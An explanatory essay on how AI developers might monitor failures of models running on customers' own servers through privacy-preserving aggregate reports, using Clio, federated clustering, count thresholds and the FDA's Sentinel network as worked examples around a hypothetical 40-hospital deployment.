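# Learning how AI is used in customer-run deployments from aggregate reports

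## What developers cannot see in customer-run AI systems

The company that develops an AI model is often not the one that runs it. Many people use a language model through the developer's own website or app, so their conversations pass through the developer's servers. Other copies run on a hospital's or bank's own machines, on a network with no outside connection, or on a phone. Some run on the developer's servers under a contract that bars the developer from reading or keeping the text. In such settings, the developer may know little more than that it has licensed a model or that somebody has downloaded one.

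This is a problem because developers correct their models partly by watching what goes wrong after release. A possible remedy is for each customer to analyse its conversations on its own machines and send back only aggregates, meaning counts, rates or descriptions that cover many conversations without including any of them. Here, a customer is an organisation that runs a model for its own staff or clients, and a user is a person who converses with the model. No published system appears to do this from end to end for language models on customers' own servers. Parts of it exist in systems for hosted chat and for phones, and a design for the rest has to start from those parts.

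### What comes back from each kind of deployment

Hosted consumer chat gives a developer the fullest view of how its AI is used. When a person types into Claude.ai, the public chat site of the AI company Anthropic, the text arrives on Anthropic's servers. The company built Clio to study these conversations, using the model itself to sort them into groups. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes two versions of it. Employees using the research version see only the groups and never the raw conversations, while a small number of authorised staff can trace the safety version's results back to individual accounts.

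Business customers of a hosted model also send their text to the developer's servers, but a contract governs what the developer may do with it. Anthropic's strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the company agrees not to keep the text. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, says each organisation has to obtain this separately, through a sales conversation and a signed addendum.

Published research on Claude has mostly excluded such customers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, left out Team, Enterprise and API customers to study individual use. (The API is the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.) In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool to study their own questions, on about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026),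 every conversation came from a user on a Free, Pro or Max plan, so the same customers were excluded again.

Anthropic does analyse some business traffic. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and firms use Claude, has covered the API since September 2025. The September edition used 1 million transcripts, drawn at random from a pool of API customers who accounted for roughly half of the traffic on Anthropic's own API. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) did the same kind of analysis on transcripts from November 2025 in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, and by June Anthropic (2026) had switched from week-long samples to sampling conversations every day. The data still have limits. Each record in the September sample was one prompt with its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. The index also counts only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic,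 which PPC Land, a trade outlet, distinguishes from use of Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

Developers probably cannot extrapolate from consumer chat to customer-run systems either, because API use differs from consumer use. In the September 2025 data, Anthropic classed 77% of API transcripts as automation, which mostly meant that the customer handed over a whole task, while Claude.ai conversations split almost evenly between automation and collaboration. Education and library tasks made up 12.3% of use on Claude.ai and 3.6% on the API. Organisations that keep their conversations on their own machines may differ from consumers at least as much, but nobody has comparable figures for them.

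A model on a phone can run without sending any data out. Android's SafetyCore, for example, is a system service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content, and Google has committed to keeping user content on the device. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) lists problems that engineers cannot detect just by knowing that an on-device model is running: a translation model may handle new slang in one region poorly, an image classifier may do worse under the lighting in certain places, and people may ignore suggested replies that are technically correct but socially awkward. Google plans to use a system that reveals only anonymised totals to collect metadata on how well SafetyCore's detectors work. The paper described this in the future tense in May 2026, so it does not yet show what developers can learn from such totals.

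In a self-hosted deployment the model runs on machines that the customer controls, and the conversations do not reach the developer. The software that serves the model may still report something. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, is a useful case because anyone can read its reporting code. By default it sends what vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* calls anonymous usage data. The published example includes the cloud provider, the processor, the number and type of graphics chips, the model's architecture, the software version and technical settings such as numerical precision. In the source code, vLLM sends one full message at start-up and then a short one every ten minutes, with a random identifier, the time and any runtime values that other parts of the program have registered. No field holds a prompt or an answer. (The slot for runtime values is open-ended, so a later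 version could carry more. A comment in the code mentions performance metrics.)

vLLM sends even this limited data to its own server, not to the model's developer. The server's operators use it to decide which hardware and models to support best. The architecture field in the example reads "OPTForCausalLM", which identifies a family of models but not the particular weights the customer has loaded. Customers can turn off the reporting by setting an environment variable or creating an empty file. On an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, the attempt to send fails, the program ignores the error, and the record stays in a file on the local disk. Data leaves such a network only when somebody deliberately transfers it, usually after a review.

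vLLM is not unusual in this. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has its own server software, and the example in Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* goes down to the temperature of the graphics chip. The software also reports when the server starts and stops and, unless the customer opts out, the traces that programmers use to locate a software error. Those traces can help to explain why a server crashed. They do not help to explain why a model gave a bad answer.

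Developers see least when someone modifies an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. TRL, a Hugging Face library for further training of such models, sends one message each time a program sets up a trainer. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the message contains the library's version, the type of trainer and the model's architecture, with "other" in place of anything custom or private. Hugging Face can therefore estimate how often people retrain models with the Llama architecture. But neither Hugging Face nor Meta, Llama's developer, can learn from the message what the retrained model does afterwards. Even if Meta received a report of bad behaviour, it would be hard to know whether the original model or the retraining caused it.

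### What iterative deployment needs

A developer that practises iterative deployment releases a model in stages and uses what it learns from real use to correct that model and its successors. The argument for this approach is that pre-release benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin and colleagues point out. Observation after release can reveal issues those tests missed, and the developer can then write new tests and safeguards for the next model.

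"What it learns from real use" covers at least five different kinds of signal:

- What people use the model for. In a sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development alone accounted for over 10%. A developer that knows this has some idea of which abilities deserve the most testing.
- How often known failures occur. A safety classifier, for example, is a program that flags harmful requests, and it can flag innocent ones or miss harmful ones. To track either error a developer needs a definition, a count of cases and the total number of conversations.
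- What changes after an update. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was one of the three groups in the 2026 pilot, Anthropic chose a sampling window that straddled a Claude release, so that the researchers could compare use before and after it. Such a comparison works only if the measurement stays the same on both sides.
- Failures that nobody had defined. No counter exists for these in advance. Analysts have to come across them, for instance by browsing groups of similar conversations without a fixed question in mind. Anthropic has used Clio in this way around launches of new capabilities and before major world events.
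- Single severe events. One conversation in which a model gives real help with an attack can matter more than any rate, and a developer will want to know exactly what happened in it.

The five kinds need very different data. Once someone has defined a failure, a customer could report its rate, and any change in that rate, as numbers without sending any text. Finding undefined failures requires descriptions detailed enough for a reader to notice something unexpected, but more detailed descriptions are more likely to identify a person or an organisation. A severe event requires the case itself, or something close to it, which an aggregate leaves out. In hosted chat, the developer can fall back on the account behind a conversation, but it can't do this with a self-hosted model. Current telemetry from vLLM or Hugging Face's server includes none of the five.

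Regulation gives some developers another reason to seek information about how their models are used. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model once it is on the market. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Commitment 3 includes this monitoring in the analysis of a model's systemic risks, and Measure 3.5 specifies it. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Providers may also show compliance by means other than the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission begins enforcement. A commitment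 to monitor does not in itself give a developer access to customers' servers, so a developer whose model runs largely on them still needs information that the customers are willing to release.

### Aggregates, and an example with 40 hospitals

An aggregate report can still reveal information about a person if a count is small enough. For example, "one conversation about a rare disease, at this hospital, in March" may identify a patient. Systems of this kind therefore apply a minimum-size threshold, which drops any group or count that covers too few users or conversations. Anthropic applies such minimums to both conversations and accounts, and plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies. When many separate parties hold the data, the approach is called federated analytics. Each party computes on its own data, and analysts receive only the combined result. Gascón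 and Raykova report that Google uses it for its keyboard, Gboard, and for the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. Some of these systems add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result.

How much a developer could learn this way depends heavily on the number of customers, users and conversations. Suppose that 40 hospitals each host the same model on their own machines. Each hospital has 1,000 users, mostly doctors, nurses and administrators, who together hold 50,000 conversations a month, or 50 per user. Across all the hospitals, that makes 40,000 users and 2 million conversations a month.

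Suppose also that the model leaves a drug allergy out of a patient summary in 1 conversation in 20,000. That makes about 100 cases a month across 2 million conversations, and an average of 2.5 at a single hospital with 50,000 conversations. Each case affects a different user. None of these users sees a pattern, because each has only one faulty summary among about 50 conversations and may not notice the omission.

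The hospitals are not much better placed to notice a problem. If cases fall at random, at an average of 2.5 per hospital each month, about three of the 40 hospitals will have none in a given month and one or two will have six or more, even with no real difference between the hospitals. If an update to the model doubles the failure rate, a typical hospital goes from 2.5 cases a month to 5. Its staff could hardly distinguish that from bad luck, since even at the old rate about one hospital in nine has five or more cases in any month. Across all 40 hospitals, the total rises from about 100 to about 200, while chance alone seldom moves it by more than 20.

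## Turning conversations into categories on the customer's machines

Each hospital has to find which of its 50,000 monthly conversations contain an allergy omission before anyone can add up the omissions across 40 hospitals. Staff cannot read every conversation, so a model has to do most of the sorting. Anthropic has published the steps and prompts of Clio, which sorts hosted chat conversations this way, so a customer could in principle run the same steps locally with a different model.

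### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a nurse pastes in the notes of Margaret Hale, a 67-year-old patient recovering from pneumonia on ward 4B, and asks the model for a discharge summary. The draft leaves out her penicillin allergy. The nurse points this out, and the model corrects the draft.

Clio first answers a set of questions, called facets, about every conversation. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent, and a language model answers the rest. One facet Tamkin and colleagues used was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" They instructed the model to answer in at most two English sentences, without names, locations or other proper nouns.

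The choice of question largely determines what survives this step. The nurse requested a discharge summary, so a perfectly good answer need not mention the allergy. To pick up the omission, the hospital would need a second facet, such as "What mistake in the model's answer did the user point out, if any?" (The last two words matter, because a model that has to name a mistake in every conversation will name one even when little went wrong.)

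Next, a small separate model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. If xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and m(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains it, k-means tries to make this sum as small as possible:

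Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

K-means puts each embedding in the cluster with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, the number of clusters, because somebody could use them to estimate how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

A larger model then writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of up to ten words. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart.

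A large dataset can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio also builds a hierarchy. It embeds each cluster's name and description and groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to a parent category and renames each parent to fit its clusters. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse.

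For the nurse's conversation, the results might look like this (the wording is made up):

| After this step | What exists |
|---|---|
| Raw conversation | The full notes, with Margaret Hale's name, age, ward and allergy, the faulty draft and the nurse's correction |
| Facet extraction | Request: "to write a discharge summary for a patient recovering from pneumonia". Mistake: "the draft left out a drug allergy". User messages: 2 |
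| Embedding | 768 numbers for the request and, if the hospital clusters that facet too, 768 for the mistake |
| Clustering | A cluster number, which the request shares with 239 others |
| Description | "Write discharge summaries from clinical notes", with two sentences about the whole cluster |
| Hierarchy | The cluster sits under "Draft and edit clinical documents", which sits under "Help with hospital paperwork" |

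In a customer-run version, only the last two rows and their counts might leave the hospital. Everything above them would stay on the hospital's machines, including the embeddings, which are derived from summaries of single conversations.

### The four privacy layers

Clio protects privacy at four points in this process:

1. In the extraction prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to leave private details out of each summary.
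2. Clio applies its minimum-size thresholds to the clusters.
3. In the description prompt, Anthropic again instructs the model to leave private details out.
4. Another model audits the finished clusters. It scores each name and description from 1 to 5 according to how closely it could identify somebody, and Clio removes clusters that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, using as judge the auditing model, which had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the summary step, and none of the cluster descriptions contained any such information. These results cover only accidental disclosure, because nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the layers.

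A hospital would probably need stricter settings. The auditor accepts a score of 3, which means a description might narrow the candidates to a few thousand people. That may be reasonable for a public chat site with users in many countries. But when a report is known to come from one hospital, there are far fewer candidates to begin with, and a description such as "questions about a rare clotting disorder in pregnancy" could identify one patient without naming her.

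The minimum-size threshold can also fail to protect patients here, because it counts accounts and patients don't have accounts. If ten nurses and doctors each ask the model about Margaret Hale, the resulting cluster has ten users even though all their conversations are about one patient.

### What Anthropic measured in 2024

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, and a model then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the chats in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. They attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness when writing and sorting the chats.

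They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

These results are encouraging for broad topics but are much weaker evidence about rare failures. A chat that Claude wrote to fit a category is likely to be tidier than a real one, and a system could place every discharge summary in the right category while missing all the allergy omissions. The figures also come from two models, Claude 3 Haiku for extraction and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for description. A hospital that used a local model would have to repeat the tests, including the privacy test, because a different model may be better or worse at leaving out names.

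Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Of this, $45 was for extracting one facet, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation (a token is a word or part of a word). But their estimate for describing clusters looks low. With 1,000 clusters, 100 summaries per cluster and 100 tokens per summary, the larger model would have to read 10 million tokens, and they counted only 1 million. Correcting this adds about $27 at the prices they used, keeping the total under $80. A hospital can mainly use the token counts, since it would run the models itself rather than pay Anthropic for each token.

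### Fixed categories and open clusters

Clio derives its categories from the conversations by clustering them. The alternative is to write the list of categories first and have a model choose from it.

OpenAI's researchers did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details. Five classifiers, each a language model with a written prompt, then labelled the message, using some of the earlier messages as context. For example, one classifier chose a topic and another decided whether the message was for work. The researchers never saw the messages. For a subset of users, they also related the labels to data on education and employment, and in that analysis they published nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users. Hicke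 and Tomlinson (2026), who studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot in a similar way, reported only figures that covered more than 200 users.

Fixed labels make it easier to protect privacy than written descriptions do. If the software rejects any answer not on the list, a classifier cannot write a patient's name into the report, though it may still pick the wrong label.

Predefined categories also make it easier to compare one month with another. Hicke and Tomlinson took about 1,000 Copilot conversations from each day between April and September 2024 and sorted them into nine kinds of intent. Simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. The definitions and the classifier stayed the same throughout, so the fall probably reflects a real change in how people used Copilot. OpenAI now publishes a series called Signals, updated quarterly, which also classifies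 messages into predefined labels, according to its method note.

Clusters are less steady because k-means positions its centres according to the conversations it receives, so a new month's data produces new boundaries. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as forming a continuous range, so many conversations lie close to a boundary and can end up on either side of it. The model may also word the cluster names differently each time. If "Write discharge summaries from clinical notes" shrinks from 240 conversations to 180, the hospital cannot easily tell whether nurses wrote fewer summaries or 60 conversations moved to a neighbouring cluster called "Edit clinical notes".

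However, a fixed list only covers the uses somebody thought to include. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, acknowledges this problem. It uses a Google classifier with a ready-made list of subjects, which limits how the study can categorise new kinds of behaviour. The study also ignores labels with a classifier confidence below 0.5, so some unfamiliar uses may be missing from the results.

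Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied both methods to the same data in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as OpenAI's study. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had exported and submitted their ChatGPT histories. They labelled every conversation with OpenAI's 24 topics, and separately clustered each country's conversations into 36 to 53 groups. Under the fixed topics, "Practical Guidance" was the largest broad category, at 28.8%, but it doesn't distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice.

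The clusters were more specific. Earning money online, for instance, made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, and OpenAI's list has no topic for it. Some of the other discoveries are less striking than the paper suggests. OpenAI's topics already include translation, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's own results with those topics show Pakistan leading in it. The cluster for translation between Urdu and English, one of several they say have no counterpart on the list, only adds the pair of languages.

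The comparison also shows why OpenAI's topics are so broad. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a list has to be coarse to stay stable over hundreds of millions of conversations. A hospital has a narrower range of uses, so its categories could probably be more specific, such as "discharge summary", "drug dose" and "staff rota".

It makes sense to use clusters to find new categories and fixed labels to track them. Anthropic's current tool supports both. It clusters the answers to open-ended facets and, according to Anthropic, tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric ones. Clusters have revealed things that a fixed list of labels might have missed, such as a network of automated accounts producing spam.

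The allergy omissions show how clustering and fixed questions could work together. At two or three cases a month, the omissions would never form a cluster large enough to publish, but they might fall into a larger cluster of, say, 150 conversations named "Correct missing details in clinical summaries". Someone who noticed that cluster could ask which details were missing, then add a fixed yes-or-no question about whether the model left out an allergy that was in the notes. The hospital could then count the cases every month, although a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 1,000 would add 50 false ones. The count would still be too small to mean much, or to publish safely, until it was added to those of other hospitals.

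### Whether a customer could run this alone

Open-source versions of Clio already exist. *Show HN* (Phylliida, 2025), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, presents one that runs on local models. Phylliida used it with Qwen 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to organise about 400,000 public conversations, eight times the monthly volume of the hospital in the example. The post gives no accuracy figures, and privacy was not one of the tool's aims. Its output lets a reader open individual conversations, so a hospital that sent this output to a developer would be sending its patients' data.

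*Kura*, by jxnl, is another open-source reimplementation. It summarises conversations, clusters the summaries with k-means and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The example in its documentation has neither a minimum cluster size nor a model that audits the clusters, although the documentation describes the design as privacy-first. The sample output includes clusters of only ten conversations. *Kura* also saves the summaries to disk so that it can resume an interrupted run. These files need the same protection as the conversations because some summaries will still contain private details. A hospital would have to add the missing layers to either program and make sure that every request goes to a local model.

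Some evidence suggests that small models can do the classifying. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms, used Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, to sort messages into 24 fixed topics. The model was right 82% of the time on 100 English messages that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. With so few messages, the true figure could easily be seven or eight percentage points higher or lower, and accuracy on everyday chat is weak evidence of accuracy on clinical language. The two labellers sometimes disagreed, so part of the difficulty lies in the categories.

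Writing good cluster descriptions is harder, because the model has to compare many summaries while leaving out private details. Anthropic used a larger model for that step, and a hospital could do the same. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recently ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. At 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes, not counting working memory. Willison was testing multiplication, so his experiment shows that such a model can run on a desktop computer, but not how well it would describe clusters.

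A hospital that already hosts its own model may not need new hardware, because it could run the analysis at night when few people are using the system. It might still prefer a different model for the analysis. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used one model to write cluster labels and another to evaluate them, so that no model would evaluate its own output.

Under the assumptions behind Anthropic's cost estimate, extracting one facet from 50,000 conversations means reading 65 million tokens and writing 5 million. If the hospital's machine, working on many conversations at once, reads 2,000 tokens a second and writes 200, reading would take about 9 hours and writing about 7, or about 16 hours in total. These speeds are assumptions, and the hospital should measure its own.

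Hospital conversations may well be longer than average, because staff paste in notes. At 4,000 tokens per conversation, with a separate pass for each of three facets, the total rises to about 110 hours, or between four and five days. Describing 500 clusters adds 5 million tokens of reading, which takes less than an hour at the same speed, or about seven hours with a model ten times slower. One machine could still finish the whole job within a month.

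Staff time may be the bigger obstacle. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic first tested each set of questions on public conversations. After the real runs, its staff read every cluster from the open-ended facets to check for quality, privacy and safety. They removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. A hospital that reviewed 500 clusters a month this way, at two minutes each, would need about 17 hours. Checking 200 summaries against their conversations, at three minutes each, would take another 10 hours.

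That is more than three working days every month, and the people doing it would need permission to see patient data. Setting up the system might also take an engineer two to four weeks, though this is a guess, since neither open-source project reports how long a customer needed. A large hospital could probably manage this, while a small clinic could start with only fixed categories. The clinic would then have no written descriptions to review, but it couldn't discover failures that nobody had listed.

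### Logs from AI agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to search files, run programs or update records. Its log includes these steps as well as the conversation. An agent may take 50 actions after a single request, so a facet about the user's request would leave out most of what happened.

There are few public examples of aggregate analysis for agents. The clearest is METR's part of the 2026 pilot, in which Anthropic analyzed sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, using the same tool as for ordinary chats. According to Anthropic, researchers can include open-ended questions, such as what task the user is working on, and numeric ones, such as how many times Claude corrected itself. Numeric questions like this seem particularly useful for agents because the answers describe what happened during the session.

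A customer could also use an ordinary program, without a model, to count many of the relevant facts, because the log already holds them in a structured form. These include how many tools the agent used, how many actions failed, how often it asked for permission and whether the user stopped it. A model would still have to make judgements, such as whether the agent did something the user had not asked for, or whether it claimed to have finished when it had not. These are proposals for a customer-run system, and each would need testing.

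Tool names can also compromise privacy. A description that names a hospital's in-house scheduling program identifies the hospital. Requiring a minimum number of users does little to prevent this, since everyone at the hospital may use the same program.

Clio's summaries tended to leave things out when a conversation was long and covered several topics. This is likely to be worse for agent logs, which also take much longer to process. If an agent session averaged 100,000 tokens, extracting a single facet from 50,000 sessions would take the same machine about 29 days. The hospital could count the structured facts in every log and have the model read only a 5% sample, which would take a day and a half. But a sample of 2,500 sessions would usually miss a failure that happens once in 20,000 sessions.

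## Combining categories from many customers

Suppose all 40 hospitals run this analysis for a month. One finds a cluster of 150 conversations, which its local model names "Correct missing details in clinical summaries". Another finds a cluster of 90, which its model names "Fix errors in discharge letters", and a third has separate clusters for its surgical and medical wards. The developer can't simply add 150 and 90, because the two clusters have different boundaries. Some of the 90 conversations would have been in a different cluster at the first hospital.

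Giving every hospital identical software would not solve this, because two runs of Anthropic's tool on the same data produce different clusterings, according to Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers. The model may summarise one kind of behaviour in several ways, which can split a topic across clusters. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. If a nurse asks for a discharge summary and then a staff rota, one hospital may count the conversation under summaries and another under rotas.

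### Four ways to align the categories

Hospitals could align their categories in at least four ways. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on AI conversations stored by separate customers, so each is a proposal, even where its parts exist elsewhere.

The simplest method is to send every hospital the same category list, classifier, and instructions. Each hospital returns one number per category and no text. Failures that are not on the list go uncounted, as they do at a single hospital.

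Pooling also adds up the classifier's mistakes. With one false alarm per 1,000 conversations, the 50 false alarms for allergy omissions at each hospital become 2,000 across all 40, alongside about 100 real omissions. If the real cases doubled, the total would rise from 2,100 to 2,200. Chance alone can move a total of that size by about 90, so the increase would barely stand out.

The hospitals could share a set of cluster centres instead of a list. A coordinator, perhaps the developer or an independent body, would run k-means once on public or artificial conversations and send the resulting centres to every hospital. Each hospital would embed its summaries with the same model, assign each one to the nearest centre, and again return only counts. The cluster boundaries would then stay the same across months and hospitals, which isn't possible if each hospital clusters separately.

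The weakness is that even an unfamiliar conversation is assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre. If the public conversations contained nothing about drug allergies, the omissions would go into the nearest cluster, under a name that did not describe them. A hospital could set a maximum distance and count everything beyond it as "none of these". If that share rose from 1% to 3% after a model update, the developer would know that something had changed, but not what.

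Federated clustering avoids this by having the hospitals compute the centres jointly from their own conversations. In the standard version, the coordinator sends out k starting centres. Each hospital h assigns its summaries to them and returns two things for each cluster j: the number of summaries, nⱼ(h), and the sum of their embeddings, sⱼ(h). The coordinator then calculates the new centre:

cⱼ = Σₕ sⱼ(h) / Σₕ nⱼ(h)

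It sends the new centres back, and everyone repeats the process until the centres stop changing. The result is the same as running k-means on all 2 million conversations in one place from the same starting centres. But this can take many rounds, and an air-gapped hospital would have to review a transfer in each direction each round.

Dennis, Li and Smith (2021), in *Heterogeneity for the Win*, reduce this to a single message from each site. In their k-FED method, each site clusters its own data and sends its local centres to the coordinator. The coordinator starts with one site's centres and keeps adding the centre farthest from those it already has, until it has k. It then uses these k to sort all the local centres into groups, and each data point joins the group of its local centre. A site that was offline can join later without any work from the others, which would suit hospitals that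 export data only occasionally.

However, k-FED's mathematical guarantees fit hospital conversations poorly. They require cluster centres to be very far apart compared with the spread of the points around them, but types of conversation blend into one another. They also work best when each site has data from at most √k of the k clusters. With 400 clusters overall, that means no more than 20 at any hospital. Forty hospitals that all write discharge summaries and staff rotas would probably each have most of the 400. k-FED might still give useful results, but someone would have to test it.

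Rare failures are also hard to isolate. k-FED would merge a hospital's two or three allergy omissions into a larger local cluster before anything left the hospital. The version with many rounds could in principle group all 100 omissions together, but k would have to be 20,000 for clusters to average 100 conversations out of 2 million.

Federated clustering also reveals more than counts do. A centre is an average of embeddings, and if a local cluster contains one conversation, its centre is that conversation's embedding. Dennis and colleagues state that privacy is not their main focus. Hospital staff could not easily check the data before releasing it, because 500 centres of 768 numbers each contain 384,000 numbers in total, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they describe a patient. The joint clusters would also have no names until somebody described the conversations in them.

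In the remaining option, each hospital completes its own analysis and sends the coordinator the names, descriptions and sizes of its clusters. The coordinator then groups similar descriptions, much as Clio does when it builds its hierarchy. This gives the developer the most to read, so it is the best of the four options for finding failures that nobody had defined. If 12 hospitals separately report a cluster about details missing from summaries, somebody will probably notice the problem.

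The sizes would add up only roughly, though, because the local clusters have different boundaries. The wording is also an unreliable measure of severity. Anthropic warns that cluster names tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, and that its tool may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If hospitals used different models to write their descriptions, a hospital whose model used harsher wording could appear to have worse problems. Written descriptions are also the most likely to identify someone, because they can repeat distinctive phrases from the conversations.

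Hospitals might send reviewed descriptions a few times a year to supply new categories for the shared list. The conversations stay at the hospitals, so any hospital that had kept them could also apply a new category to earlier months. The developer could then see whether a failure began with a particular update, even if nobody was counting it at the time.

### What local thresholds do to a rare failure

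Even if the hospitals share a category for allergy omissions, the developer may never receive the count. Suppose that each hospital drops any category with fewer than 50 conversations in a month. About 100 omissions across 40 hospitals is an average of 2.5 each, so every hospital drops the category, even though the total is twice the minimum. Up to 1,960 cases a month, 49 at each hospital, could go unreported.

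A lower local threshold allows some cases to be reported but distorts the trend. With a minimum of five, about four hospitals would happen to have enough cases in a given month, and they would report about 24 in total. If an update doubled the failure rate, about 22 hospitals would report roughly 147 cases, a sixfold increase in the reported number when the true number had only doubled.

Hospitals can reduce this distortion by reporting "fewer than five" instead of nothing. *Secondary use of patient data within decentralized studies* (Zoch, Gierschner and colleagues, 2024) used this rule in studies of rare diseases at 17 German university hospitals. It concluded that the rule protected privacy but limited what the studies could learn, since a few cases can make a large difference when a disease is rare. In the allergy example, the developer could work out that the total was between about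 57 and 154 before the update and between about 164 and 216 after it. That would show an increase, but of anything from 7% to almost fourfold.

It would be better to apply the minimum to the pooled count. But a hospital can't send the developer its count of three, because the minimum exists to hide counts that small. Cryptography can let the hospitals add up their counts without showing them to anyone.

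*VaultDB* (Rogers, Adetoro and colleagues, 2022) did this with patient records from three health organisations in Chicago. The organisations jointly counted people with high blood pressure by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The software suppressed counts below 11 only after combining them, so a count could reach 11 even if no organisation reached it alone. Simple totals took 5 to 15 seconds to compute, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The system assumes that the organisations follow the protocol and don't collude.

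Google also applies a threshold to pooled data when it looks for new words that people type on Gboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. An earlier system took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. Google changed both the threshold and the point at which it adds random noise. The earlier system added noise on every phone, and the new one adds it after combining the data, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

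A pooled minimum needs extra rules, because a total of 60 might consist of 58 cases at one hospital and two elsewhere, and would then mostly describe that hospital. The coordinator could also require that at least ten hospitals have a case. Each hospital would add a 1 to a second hidden total if it has a case and a 0 if it doesn't, so the coordinator could check this without learning which hospitals have cases.

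People who appear at more than one hospital are a smaller problem. In the Chicago study, between 2.4% and 10.1% of each organisation's patients also had records at another. A doctor who works at two hospitals would similarly count as two users. Removing these duplicates requires matching individuals across hospitals, so it may be easier to set the minimum slightly higher.

Applying a minimum to the pooled count works only when every hospital counts the same thing. It doesn't help with written descriptions, because a hospital would have to describe a cluster of only three conversations before anyone could combine it with clusters from other hospitals. Rare failures that nobody has defined therefore remain the hardest to find.

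### How drug-safety networks do it

The closest working precedents come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a network called Sentinel to look for harm from drugs already on sale. The records stay with insurers and health systems, called data partners. About 138.7 million people are currently adding new data to the network, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

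Data partners first convert their records to a common format. Each query is a computer program that runs unmodified at every site (Sentinel Coordinating Center, 2016). Each partner retrieves and reviews the program, runs it on its own data behind its own firewall, then reviews the results and returns them for the centre to combine. The results are normally summaries, but the Sentinel Initiative allows partners to send information about individuals, without direct identifiers, when a query specifically needs it.

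One recent query concerned GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking them. It used Sentinel to compare intentional self-harm between people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug and those who had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes medicine. The comparison covered 2,243,138 people from 10 data partners (FDA, 2026).

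The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports adjusted rates of 1.13 cases per 1,000 person-years for GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 for the comparison group. A person-year is one person followed for one year. The estimated risk with GLP-1 drugs was 0.93 times that of the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.08. A partner that followed 10,000 patients for a year would have expected about 11 cases, far too few to support this finding on its own.

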